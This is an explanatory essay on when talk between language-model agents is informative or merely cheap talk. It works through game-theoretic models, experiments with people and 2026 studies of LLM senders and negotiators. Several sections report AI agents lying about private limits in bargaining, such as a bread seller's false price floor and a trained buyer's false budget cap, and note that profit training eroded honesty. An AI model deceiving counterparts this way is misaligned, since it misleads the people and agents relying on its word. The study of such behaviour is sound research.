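# When talk between language-model agents is informative and when it is cheap

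## What makes a message informative, and when is it cheap?

In game theory, a message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and the listener has no way to check it. Such messages can still carry information, and economists, philosophers and biologists have spent decades working out when a listener should believe them, mostly with people, firms and animals in mind. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are language models that act on their own outputs. These agents haggle over prices, divide up work and report to one another in ordinary text, and one agent's text is often all that another has to go on.

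In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, bargain over a loaf of bread. The seller's agent had a floor of $1.32, the price at which it could always sell to the market, and the buyer's agent had a ceiling of $2.64. Neither knew the other's limit, but the buyer's prompt gave a range for the seller's floor, from $1.20 to $2.35, with every value equally likely. In the fourth round, the seller's agent wrote that it could not go below $2.30.

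Suppose a buyer's agent reads that sentence with a bid still to make. Before reading it, the agent should have put the chance of a floor at or above $2.30 at about 4%, since only five cents of the 115-cent range lie that high. Taking the sentence at face value would raise that chance to 100%. But a seller with a floor of $1.32 or $1.80 would also like the buyer to believe it. If every seller writes this sentence whatever its floor, the buyer should still expect a floor of about $1.78, the middle of the range. The buyer also had a reason to doubt the sentence, because two rounds earlier the seller had complained that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", which, read literally, puts its costs no higher than $1.50.

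### The parts of the game

The simplest model of this situation has two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact, called the state, that the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver reads it and chooses an action. Each party then gets a payoff, a number that depends on the state and the action. In the bread sale, the seller's agent is the sender, its floor is the state, the sentence about $2.30 is the message and the buyer's next bid is the action. Each side's payoff is the distance between the final price and its limit. The deal closed at $2.30, which gave the seller 98 cents and the buyer 34.

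A sender's strategy specifies which message to send in each state, and a receiver's strategy specifies which action to take after each message. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of a Boston church hangs no lantern if the British troops are staying home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere rides or goes home accordingly. Both men want the same outcome, and neither could do better by changing his strategy while the other keeps to his. A set of strategies and beliefs is an equilibrium when no player could gain from such a change.

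Equilibria need not be sensible. If the sexton hangs lanterns at random, Revere does best to ignore them, and the sexton then has no reason to hang them any other way. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that every game with costless messages has one, even when both sides would gain from talking. They regard it as absurd between people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

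Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the same vocabulary to language models in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The main formal difference they note is that the strategy space is larger, since an agent chooses among all the texts it could write, while the sexton had three signals.

### True, informative, credible, believed

Everyday talk about honesty confuses four properties of a message, which can be true, informative, credible or believed. A message is true if its literal meaning matches the state. It is informative if its content varies with the state, so that hearing it should change a rational receiver's beliefs. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define a signal as carrying information when the probability of some state given the signal differs from its probability without the signal. A message is credible if the sender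 would want the receiver to believe it only when it is true. It is believed if the receiver's beliefs actually move towards its literal meaning.

Farrell and Rabin explain credibility with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. An employer must give her a demanding or an undemanding job and initially considers the two ability levels equally likely. In the first version, a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which bores her. A low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Sally is better off in both cases if the employer knows her ability, so she can tell the truth and be believed. In the second version, the demanding job pays well enough that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it. Sally would then claim high ability whether or not she had it, so the employer would learn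 nothing from the claim.

The seller of bread is in the second position. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) examines a similar case, in which a seller posts a price for a single good after costless talk with a single buyer. It proves that such talk cannot make either side better off than silence would. Roughly, every buyer would choose whichever words bring the lowest price, so the seller learns nothing from them. The theorem does not hold when there are several goods to trade. It also does not cover the bread game, where both sides name prices at once, although the temptation to misstate one's limit is the same there.

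The four properties do not always occur together. A sender that answers "yes" to every question is right half the time when yes and no are equally likely, but its answers carry no information. Conversely, a false statement can be very informative. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the sender's role in a standard game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed it by a fixed amount, the bias. The models tended to report the state plus the bias, such as 0.62 when the state was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12. That report is false, but a receiver who knows that the models do this can subtract 0.12 to recover the state.

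That report is informative but not credible. If the receiver always subtracts 0.12, the sender would do better to write 0.74 to get the 0.62 it wants. The models' habit is therefore not an equilibrium, and a receiver who relies on it is relying on the sender's disposition rather than its incentives.

Some signals are informative even though they make no claim that could be true or false. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges between people and found that items listed at exact multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. The paper argues that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale.

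### Measuring information

Mutual information puts a number on how much a message reveals. It is the average reduction in the listener's uncertainty about the state, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Take a question with a yes or no answer and even odds, such as whether a supplier has a part in stock, and a sender that tells the truth with probability q in either case. Before the message the listener faces one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards it faces

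H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

and the message has delivered 1 − H(q). At q = 0.9 the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and makes the message worth 0.53.

| Probability of truth, q | Chance that the state is "yes" after the message "yes" | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information delivered (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
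| 0.75 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The information in a message falls faster than the sender's honesty. A message from a sender that tells the truth three times in four carries less than a fifth of a bit. The table is also symmetric around a truth rate of one half, so a sender that lies nine times in ten is as informative as one that tells the truth nine times in ten, provided the listener knows which it is dealing with. A listener that knows the sender usually lies can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time, while one that takes the same answers at face value is right 10% of the time.

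The proviso matters because a listener that doesn't know q may learn nothing from a message. Suppose the message comes from one of two senders, with q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and the listener thinks each equally likely. Averaged over the two, the answer is right half the time, so a single message gives this listener no information. A record of the sender's past answers and whether they were right would let the listener tell which sender it has and recover the 0.53 bits.

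When the state can take many values, researchers often divide mutual information by the initial uncertainty about the state, so that 0 means babbling and 1 means full revelation. On that scale, the exaggerating models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues studied averaged about 0.82 at the largest bias tested. The score depends on how the listener reads the messages. The same messages looked like near-babbling when the team replaced its number-reading decoder with one that used only sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), because embeddings do not preserve the value of a figure such as 0.0592.

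### Facts, plans, costs and checks

Blume and colleagues separate messages that convey private information from those that signal intentions, make promises or issue threats. The state is already settled when a sender describes it, but a sender that announces its next move can still make the announcement true or false. The listener therefore has to ask whether the sender will want to follow through. Many messages both describe a state and announce a move. "I can't go below $2.30" describes a floor and predicts that the agent will refuse $2.20. The description was false, but the prediction might still have held if the agent had decided to stand firm.

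Messages also differ in what backs them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines cheap talk as costless, non-binding communication with no direct effect on payoffs and no enforceable truthfulness. Farrell and Rabin stress that talk still affects payoffs indirectly, as soon as somebody responds to it, and that a misled listener may choose an action that hurts the speaker too. This gives an able Sally a reason to be truthful even though nobody fines her for lying.

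In every round of the bread game, each agent submitted a sentence, which was cheap talk, and a price, which was binding. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the sale went through at the midpoint. An ask of $2.30 therefore committed the seller to accept any bid at or above that price, whereas writing that it could go no lower didn't commit it to anything. A costly signal costs some types of sender more than others, so only some find it worth sending. A verifiable claim is one that the receiver can check, as the buyer could have done with a wholesale invoice.

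### From state to action

A message can guide the receiver's action only if three links hold: the message depends on the state or on what the sender intends to do, the receiver's belief depends on the message, and the receiver's action depends on that belief. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) measures the whole chain at once, as the mutual information between states and the receiver's acts, because a receiver can ignore informative signals. The acts cannot carry more information about the state than the signals did, and they often carry less. If each of the three links in the yes/no example works 90% of the time, with independent errors, the action matches the state only 76% of the time and carries 0.20 bits about it, compared with 0.53 bits in the message.

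A transcript in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a receiver acting on a false message. A buyer's agent with a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne offered $30 and wrote that it could go no higher. The seller's agent, whose cost was $23.24, noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and accepted.

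The bread sale is different, though it looks similar. The buyer's agent bid $2.30 in the fourth round, which agrees with the seller's claim about its floor, but the claim could not have produced the bid because both agents submitted their text and prices at the same moment. Averages in the same study are also a reason not to infer one link from another. When only the seller knew both limits, an automated judge rated the sellers as misleading and the buyers as mildly trusting, yet the sellers got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade.

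### What counts as payoff and intent for a language model

Economists who run these games with people usually pay the players according to the outcome. A language model gets a description of the payoff in its prompt, which may not determine what it does. In the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, telling models to maximise their own payoff produced messages about as informative as telling them that honesty mattered. In other settings, models are more sensitive to wording. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to a tension between a model's training as a helpful assistant and the demands of playing to win.

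Training can strengthen a payoff's influence on what an agent says. Liu and colleagues rewarded their buyer with the share of the available gains it captured (budget minus price, divided by budget minus the seller's cost), regardless of whether its claims were true. Before training, the model offered $56 for the same cologne, truthfully called this its maximum, paid it and scored zero. After training, it opened at $10, made its false claim about $30 and scored 0.79. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise trained agents on profit alone, and the agents' rated honesty fell by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers.

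*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the general principle that an informative way of communicating will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium of the game. This applies to agents trained on that game's payoffs. An off-the-shelf model was rewarded in training for helpfulness, honesty or success at other tasks, so it can keep revealing what a self-interested player would hide. For such a model, game theory provides a benchmark for its behaviour and possibly a forecast of how further training would change it.

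Intent is similarly hard to establish. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take "lying" and "believing" as metaphors when the words describe these agents. Researchers can observe a model's conduct and the private plan that many experiments ask it to write before it acts. The plan sometimes shows whether the agent meant to deceive. The trained buyer in the cologne sale noted privately that $35 was within its budget just before it claimed that $30 was its limit. The bread seller's plan for the fourth round mentioned only a wish to signal that a deal was close. It contained no decision to deceive, and a reader can tell that the message was false only by comparing it with the $1.32 in the agent's prompt. A plan is also just more text from the same model, and the model may act on something else. Researchers can test conduct separately by changing the floor in the prompt to see whether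 the message changes, or by refusing the price to see whether the agent lowers it. The bread transcript doesn't include a refusal, because the buyer had already agreed to pay.

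## When can costless talk about private facts carry information?

Costless talk about a private fact can carry information when the two sides want similar enough things, and it can carry less as their wishes diverge. Crawford and Sobel (1982) made this precise with the game described earlier, in which a biased sender knows a number between 0 and 1. Most later work on cheap talk builds on it. In the standard version, all values of the state θ are equally likely, and the payoffs from the receiver's action a are:

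receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

For example, one agent might report how much of a shared computing budget its task needs, and a second agent then divides the budget. The first agent wants somewhat more than its task needs, but not all of the budget, because the rest of the project would then fail. Both agents know the size of this bias, b.

### Why the sender stays vague

If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would overstate. A receiver who corrected for this would give the sender a reason to overstate more, as in the earlier example with a bias of 0.12. No equilibrium reveals the exact state unless the bias b is zero.

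Vague messages work better than precise ones because they leave no room for a small exaggeration. In one example, the sender can say only "low" or "high", and the receiver responds with an action of 0.13 or 0.63 respectively. A sender in state 0.10 wants an action of 0.22. Saying "low" leads to an action 0.09 below that, and saying "high" leads to one 0.41 above it, so the sender truthfully says "low".

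Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range into a finite number of intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.) In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) explains why the number is finite. A sender who is indifferent between two neighbouring equilibrium actions has an ideal action halfway between them. Everyone who chooses the lower action is in a lower state than this sender, so the lower action cannot exceed this sender's state, which is b below the halfway point. The two actions are therefore at least 2b apart, and only a finite number can fit between 0 and 1.

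### How long each interval is

Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. A receiver who learns that the state lies between t_{i−1} and t_i minimises its expected squared loss by choosing the midpoint. A sender exactly at t_i must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, since otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. Its ideal action, t_i + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

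t_i + b = ½ [(t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length w, then N intervals have a total length of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Because w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

For b = 0.12 that expression is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so two is the maximum. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.74. The receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A sender at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions. A sender at 0.25 prefers the lower action and a sender at 0.27 prefers the higher one, as the equilibrium requires.

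| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Receiver's expected squared loss | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 2.55 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 1.53 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 | 1.01 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0 |

If the sender's bias b is 1/4, the first of two intervals would have length zero, so only babbling is possible at that bias or above. Sender and receiver still agree that higher states call for higher actions, but they can't use that agreement to communicate. Because each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, low reports are more precise than high ones, and the receiver learns most from a report that goes against the sender's bias. At a bias of 0.04, the lowest message narrows the state to 1% of the range and the highest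 to 49%.

### Where talk can reveal more

These limits depend on the state being a single number that can vary continuously. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender in state 0 would claim 1/4, because the resulting action would miss the sender's ideal by 1/16, whereas the action after a truthful report would miss it by 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, half the gap between neighbouring states, the lie would miss by more than the truth, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. Many facts that agents report also come in discrete steps, such as the number of machines a job needs, and a small bias need not reduce the information in those reports.

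Talk can also be informative when the private facts have more than one dimension. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and earns the same from selling either. The buyer weighs a purchase against an alternative, and all three values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off. Praise for both goods would carry no information, because every seller would offer it. Wolitzky doubts how robust such equilibria are. The seller gains equally from either message whatever the goods are worth, so even a slight private preference for selling one of them could decide what it says. A receiver with several senders can sometimes learn more by comparing their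 reports, which matters for overseers.

In more complicated games, agents may not be able to work out how much talk could reveal. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than it could guarantee itself without the sender, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The paper also gives efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the number of states is fixed or the receiver has only two actions.

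### A ceiling and several possible outcomes

As Crawford explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998), the model has exactly one equilibrium partition for each number of intervals, from one (babbling) up to the maximum. At a bias of 0.01 the maximum is seven, so there are seven possible outcomes, ranging from no information to 2.55 bits. The theory limits how much a message can reveal in equilibrium, but it doesn't predict how much a given sender and receiver will communicate.

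Before the sender learns the state, both sides would choose the most informative equilibrium. The receiver's expected loss is the variance of the state that remains after the message, and the sender's is the same variance plus b², so a vaguer message hurts both. At a bias of 0.12, moving from babbling to two intervals cuts the receiver's loss from 0.083 to 0.035 and the sender's from 0.098 to 0.050. The sender gains nothing on average from its bias, because a receiver who understands the code chooses actions that average 0.50 in every equilibrium.

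Crawford and Sobel took this as a reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find the argument unconvincing because the sender speaks after seeing the state, and senders in different states want different equilibria. For example, with b = 0.12, a sender in state 0.38 wants an action of 0.50. The receiver takes exactly that action under babbling, but takes 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium.

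Any equilibrium outcome here can arise with every message in regular use, so game theorists can't narrow down the equilibria in their usual way, by asking what a receiver should conclude from an unexpected message. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed relying on ordinary language instead. Suppose a sender can always make a new statement of the form "my state is in this set", and the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those in the set. Farrell argued that the receiver should then believe the statement, and that any equilibrium it upsets should be discarded. This test rejects too many equilibria. In the two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.12, senders whose state is above about 0.593 would gain from saying so, because the receiver would then take an action of about 0.797 instead of 0.63. Senders below that point would not gain, so the statement meets Farrell's condition and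 the equilibrium is discarded. Chen and colleagues report that in the standard version, no equilibrium survives the test whenever there is more than one.

Chen and colleagues propose a test that an equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state would not want to prove its state to the receiver, even if it could. Under babbling at b = 0.12, this sender wants an action of 0.12 but gets 0.50, so it would rather prove its state and get 0. In the two-interval equilibrium it gets 0.13 and would gain nothing by proving its state. In the standard version, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Chen and colleagues also derive the condition from small departures from pure self-interest. In one variant, both sides have a slight chance of being naive, so the sender may simply tell the truth and the receiver may simply believe it. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff.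 They also assume that higher states never lead to lower messages and higher messages never lead to lower actions. For language models trained to be honest and helpful, a little naivety on both sides is plausible, and it favours an outcome near the ceiling over babbling.

### People reveal more than the equilibrium allows

People in laboratory experiments often communicate more than the most informative equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had UCLA students play with states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and actions from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10|a − s|^1.4 points, where s was the state and a was the receiver's action. The sender's payoff was the same except that its target was s + d. The sender could name one number or have the computer draw one from a set the sender chose. No two students played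 together more than once, and they earned cash for their points. The table compares their choices with the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias d | Most informative equilibrium | State–message correlation, predicted and observed | Message–action correlation, predicted and observed | State–action correlation, predicted and observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full revelation | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
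| 1.2 | {1, 3} or {5, 7, 9} | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | {1} or {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | babbling | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

The model correctly predicts that every correlation falls as the bias grows. But at the three larger biases, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than equilibrium permits. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' actions were less correlated with the state than the theory predicts, even though the messages were more correlated with it.

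At a bias of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points but would have averaged 71.6 by ignoring the messages and choosing 5 every time. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. The messages still contained information that a careful receiver could have used. When a sender claimed 5, the true state averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1, the state in which a sender with this bias wants the receiver to choose 5. Receivers took such messages too literally. One session ran for 31 rounds at this bias, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning.

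They attribute the pattern to differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. A more calculating sender names the action they want the receiver to take, and a more calculating receiver subtracts the sender's bias from the message. About three quarters of the students fitted one of the types in this scheme.

A preference for honesty could produce similar numbers, so Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. A sender saw whether a colour was blue or green and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chose an action. If the colour was blue, both players did best with X. If it was green, the receiver did best with Y, which gave the sender only 10 points. Action Z gave each player 50 points whatever the colour. In the only equilibrium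 outcome, the receiver ignores the message and chooses Z. In the main treatment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two, and each wrote to a teammate what they expected the other side to do and why.

Receivers averaged 57.6 points, significantly above the equilibrium level of 50, so the messages carried information. Yet 85% of the senders' messages were the most profitable choice given the sender's own stated expectations. Of the senders' written comments, 95% showed concern for payoffs and 6% a wish to be truthful for its own sake. The departure from equilibrium was in their expectations, as only 7% of senders' answers predicted that the receiver would ignore the message. Many senders who saw green said "either", which was true and would earn them 50 if the receiver took it literally and played safe. But 92% of "either" messages came from senders who had seen green, so the message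 was strong evidence of green.

Each student also reported a dice roll for money, with no other player involved. Honesty in that task only weakly predicted honesty in the games. Similarly, a language model's answers to factual questions, given with no other party involved, may only weakly predict how it will bargain.

### Learning algorithms settle near the ceiling

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) simulated players who adjust to payoffs over many thousands of rounds, which neither experiment tested. Both players were simple reinforcement learners, programs that keep a running estimate of what each choice has earned and increasingly pick the one with the highest estimate. The state took one of six values from 0 to 1, the sender had six messages without any prior meaning, and the receiver had eleven actions. The players' behavior typically stabilized within a million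 rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

The learners converged almost exactly to an equilibrium at most levels of bias, and they revealed less as the bias rose. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they ended in either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, and the learners reached it. Below 0.1, full revelation is an equilibrium, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. Slower, more thorough exploration brought them closer to the most informative outcome.

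These programs are far simpler than language models and start with no language and no habit of honesty. Their results suggest that meaningful talk can arise from payoffs alone when interests are close enough, and that long training on those payoffs removes the excess revelation seen in people. Language models without such training behave more like the students than like these programs, as the next section describes.

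### What a sender gains from committing in advance

All of this assumes that the sender chooses its message after seeing the state. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender instead commits beforehand to a rule for how likely each message is in each state. The receiver knows the rule and that the sender will follow it.

Wolitzky illustrates the difference with two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and a receiver who can choose 0, 1 or 2. The sender's payoff is the number chosen. The receiver gets 0 for choosing 0, 1/3 for choosing the state's number and −1 for choosing the other state's number, so it will choose 2 only if it thinks state 2 is at least 75% likely. Suppose the sender commits to saying "2" whenever the state is 2 and a third of the time when it is 1. After hearing "2", the receiver thinks state 2 is 75% likely and is willing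 to choose 2. After hearing "1", it knows the state is 1 and chooses 1, so the sender's average payoff is 5/3.

Without commitment the scheme fails, because a sender in state 1 would always say "2". The highest payoff the sender can then get is 1. The receiver's expected payoff is 1/9 with or without commitment, compared with 1/3 if it always knew the state. In this example, commitment therefore helps only the sender, and the rule the sender picks includes deliberate lies.

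In Crawford and Sobel's standard version, a sender that could commit to a reporting rule in advance would choose to reveal everything. Its expected loss is the variance that remains after its message plus b², where b is its bias, and full disclosure removes the variance. A biased sender can therefore be worse off when it is free to lie. With a bias of 0.12, committing would reduce its expected loss from 0.050 to 0.014. Full disclosure is also the best rule at biases above 1/4, where cheap talk reveals nothing.

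A language model may seem to have this kind of commitment already. Its weights do not change during a conversation, so its chance of writing each message in each situation is fixed before it sees the state. Anyone with access can also run it many times to estimate those chances. Four hundred questions with known answers would be enough to estimate a truth rate of 90% to within about three percentage points. If the measurements show that the model reports truthfully even when lying would benefit it, a receiver can rely on this whether or not truthfulness is an equilibrium.

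The argument has some force, but fixed weights determine only how a model responds to a given input, and the prompt is part of that input. Whoever deploys a seller's agent can learn the state first and then add an instruction to exaggerate. In Wolitzky's example, suppose tests show a model to be perfectly honest, but the receiver thinks there is some probability that the operator has told this copy to always say "2". If that probability exceeds one third, the receiver's belief in state 2 after hearing "2" falls below 75%. The receiver should then choose 0, so the test record doesn't help the sender in the case where it most wants the receiver to act.

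Sampling therefore supports commitment only if the receiver can test the model with the prompt and tools it will use, and knows that nobody will change any of them afterwards. The test cases must also resemble the real ones closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both. A counterparty in a negotiation will rarely have such access, though a company that runs both agents might. Even then, the commitment lasts only until the developer trains the model again. If that training rewards profitable messages, the developer is like a sender who can still change its mind, and the limits on cheap talk apply to the next version.

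## What do language models say when their interests conflict with the listener's?

Language models with no training on a game's payoffs reveal much more than equilibrium allows, at least in Crawford and Sobel's game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues turned that game into a benchmark with the model as sender, and logged 39,569 messages from eight models at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Four models answered directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B), and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3).

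### Exaggeration that a listener can undo

The team gave each model the bias, the sender's payoff and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. To account for each model's habits as a sender, the team fitted a statistical receiver to its messages at each bias, then measured how much the messages revealed to that receiver about the state. On a scale where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1, the eight models averaged 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 for the most informative equilibria.

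The table gives details for the four models that answered directly. The fitted report is the straight line that best predicts the number in the message given the state.

| Bias | Information in equilibrium | Information observed | Fitted report | Receiver's loss in equilibrium | Receiver's loss observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.007 + 0.999 × state | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.035 + 0.994 × state | 0.013 | 0.001 |
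| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.077 + 0.968 × state | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.130 + 0.904 × state | 0.035 | 0.010 |

The models' messages did not become vague as the bias grew. The models added the bias to the state they reported, and a receiver that knew this did better than it would in any equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise payoff and telling them to be honest gave information scores within 0.04 of each other, and which instruction scored higher depended on how the team decoded the messages.

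Some of this behaviour may not be strategic. The team asked the same four models which action each side wanted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 times and Llama only once. Llama may therefore have been repeating a number from its prompt. But leaving Llama out hardly changes the average, and the models that understood the game also revealed far more than equilibrium allows.

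The study's written procedure specified the embedding decoder described earlier, which would have reversed the conclusion. With that decoder, the four models scored 0.30 on average across the positive biases, almost exactly the equilibrium average of 0.32, and would have appeared to be communicating as strategically as the theory predicts. The mistake was evident in the zero-bias condition, where the models simply reported the state, but the embedding decoder explained only 53% of the variation in it, compared with 99% for the decoder that used the number. The team also found that its planned method for counting the intervals a sender used could never return more than two, even for a simulated sender that followed the seven-interval equilibrium.

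### What happens when models get a hint

Models might fail to play the equilibrium because they can't work it out. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has but nothing else about it, so the model still had to find the unevenly spaced boundaries.

Gemini 3.5 Flash named the correct equilibrium interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. The range was 65% to 80% for GPT-5.5, 27% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 20% to 45% for Kimi K3. The four models that answered directly never named it. Some reasoning models can therefore calculate the equilibrium, but when nobody points them to it, they reveal the state almost exactly.

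In a control condition, the hint overstated the maximum number of intervals in an equilibrium by two. A model that checked the number could have rejected it and used the largest one that works. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 named an interval of the true equilibrium in at most 2% of their messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 9% to 35%. The models' success with the correct hint therefore depended heavily on the number they received. A low score could mean that a model wrote something else, such as an invented interval or an exact figure, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. Reasoning models also deliberated two to three times as long over the impossible number, and the data are incomplete for some of them. For example, GPT-5.5 has only 89 of its 200 messages at a bias of 0.12.

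Following the correct hint made senders worse off. At a bias of 0.01, a sender has an expected loss of 0.0001 if it reveals everything to a receiver that knows its strategy, and 0.0034 if it plays the seven-interval equilibrium. The reasoning models' expected loss rose from roughly 0.0001 to roughly 0.0034.

### Was honesty the profitable choice?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues take this as evidence that revealing the state was also the profitable choice. That is correct for the receiver in their study. They fitted the receiver to each sender's messages, so the receiver corrected for any constant exaggeration, and only the remaining uncertainty could hurt the sender. A sender that commits to a reporting rule in advance faces the same calculation and also does best by revealing everything.

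A sender choosing a single message is in a different position, since one message does not change how the receiver interprets messages in general. As the earlier example showed, if the receiver subtracts b, the sender does best to overstate by 2b. At a bias of 0.12, this cuts the sender's loss from 0.014 to zero. In the four-model data, the models instead added a constant that was within 0.01 of the bias at every level. This benefited them as a fixed policy, but a larger overstatement would have served them better with a receiver that had learned to correct for it.

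A sender does best by overstating by exactly b if the receiver takes numbers literally. The prompt did not say how the receiver would interpret the message, so the models' reports are consistent with a self-interested sender who expects to be believed. The students in Lafky and colleagues' study likewise sent messages that were mostly profitable given their expectations.

It is also unclear whether the reports were lies. A bare "0.62" could be a claim that the state is 0.62 or a recommendation to choose 0.62. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it, so a lie need not deceive anyone. A receiver who subtracts 0.12 from the report is not deceived on either reading.

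### Lying costs and inflated language

Economists have studied models in which exaggeration is normal and listeners can decode it. These models fit the language models' behaviour better than pure cheap talk does. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) changes Crawford and Sobel's game by assuming either that some listeners are credulous or that lying has a cost. It also removes the upper limit on the state, so that a sender can always exaggerate further.

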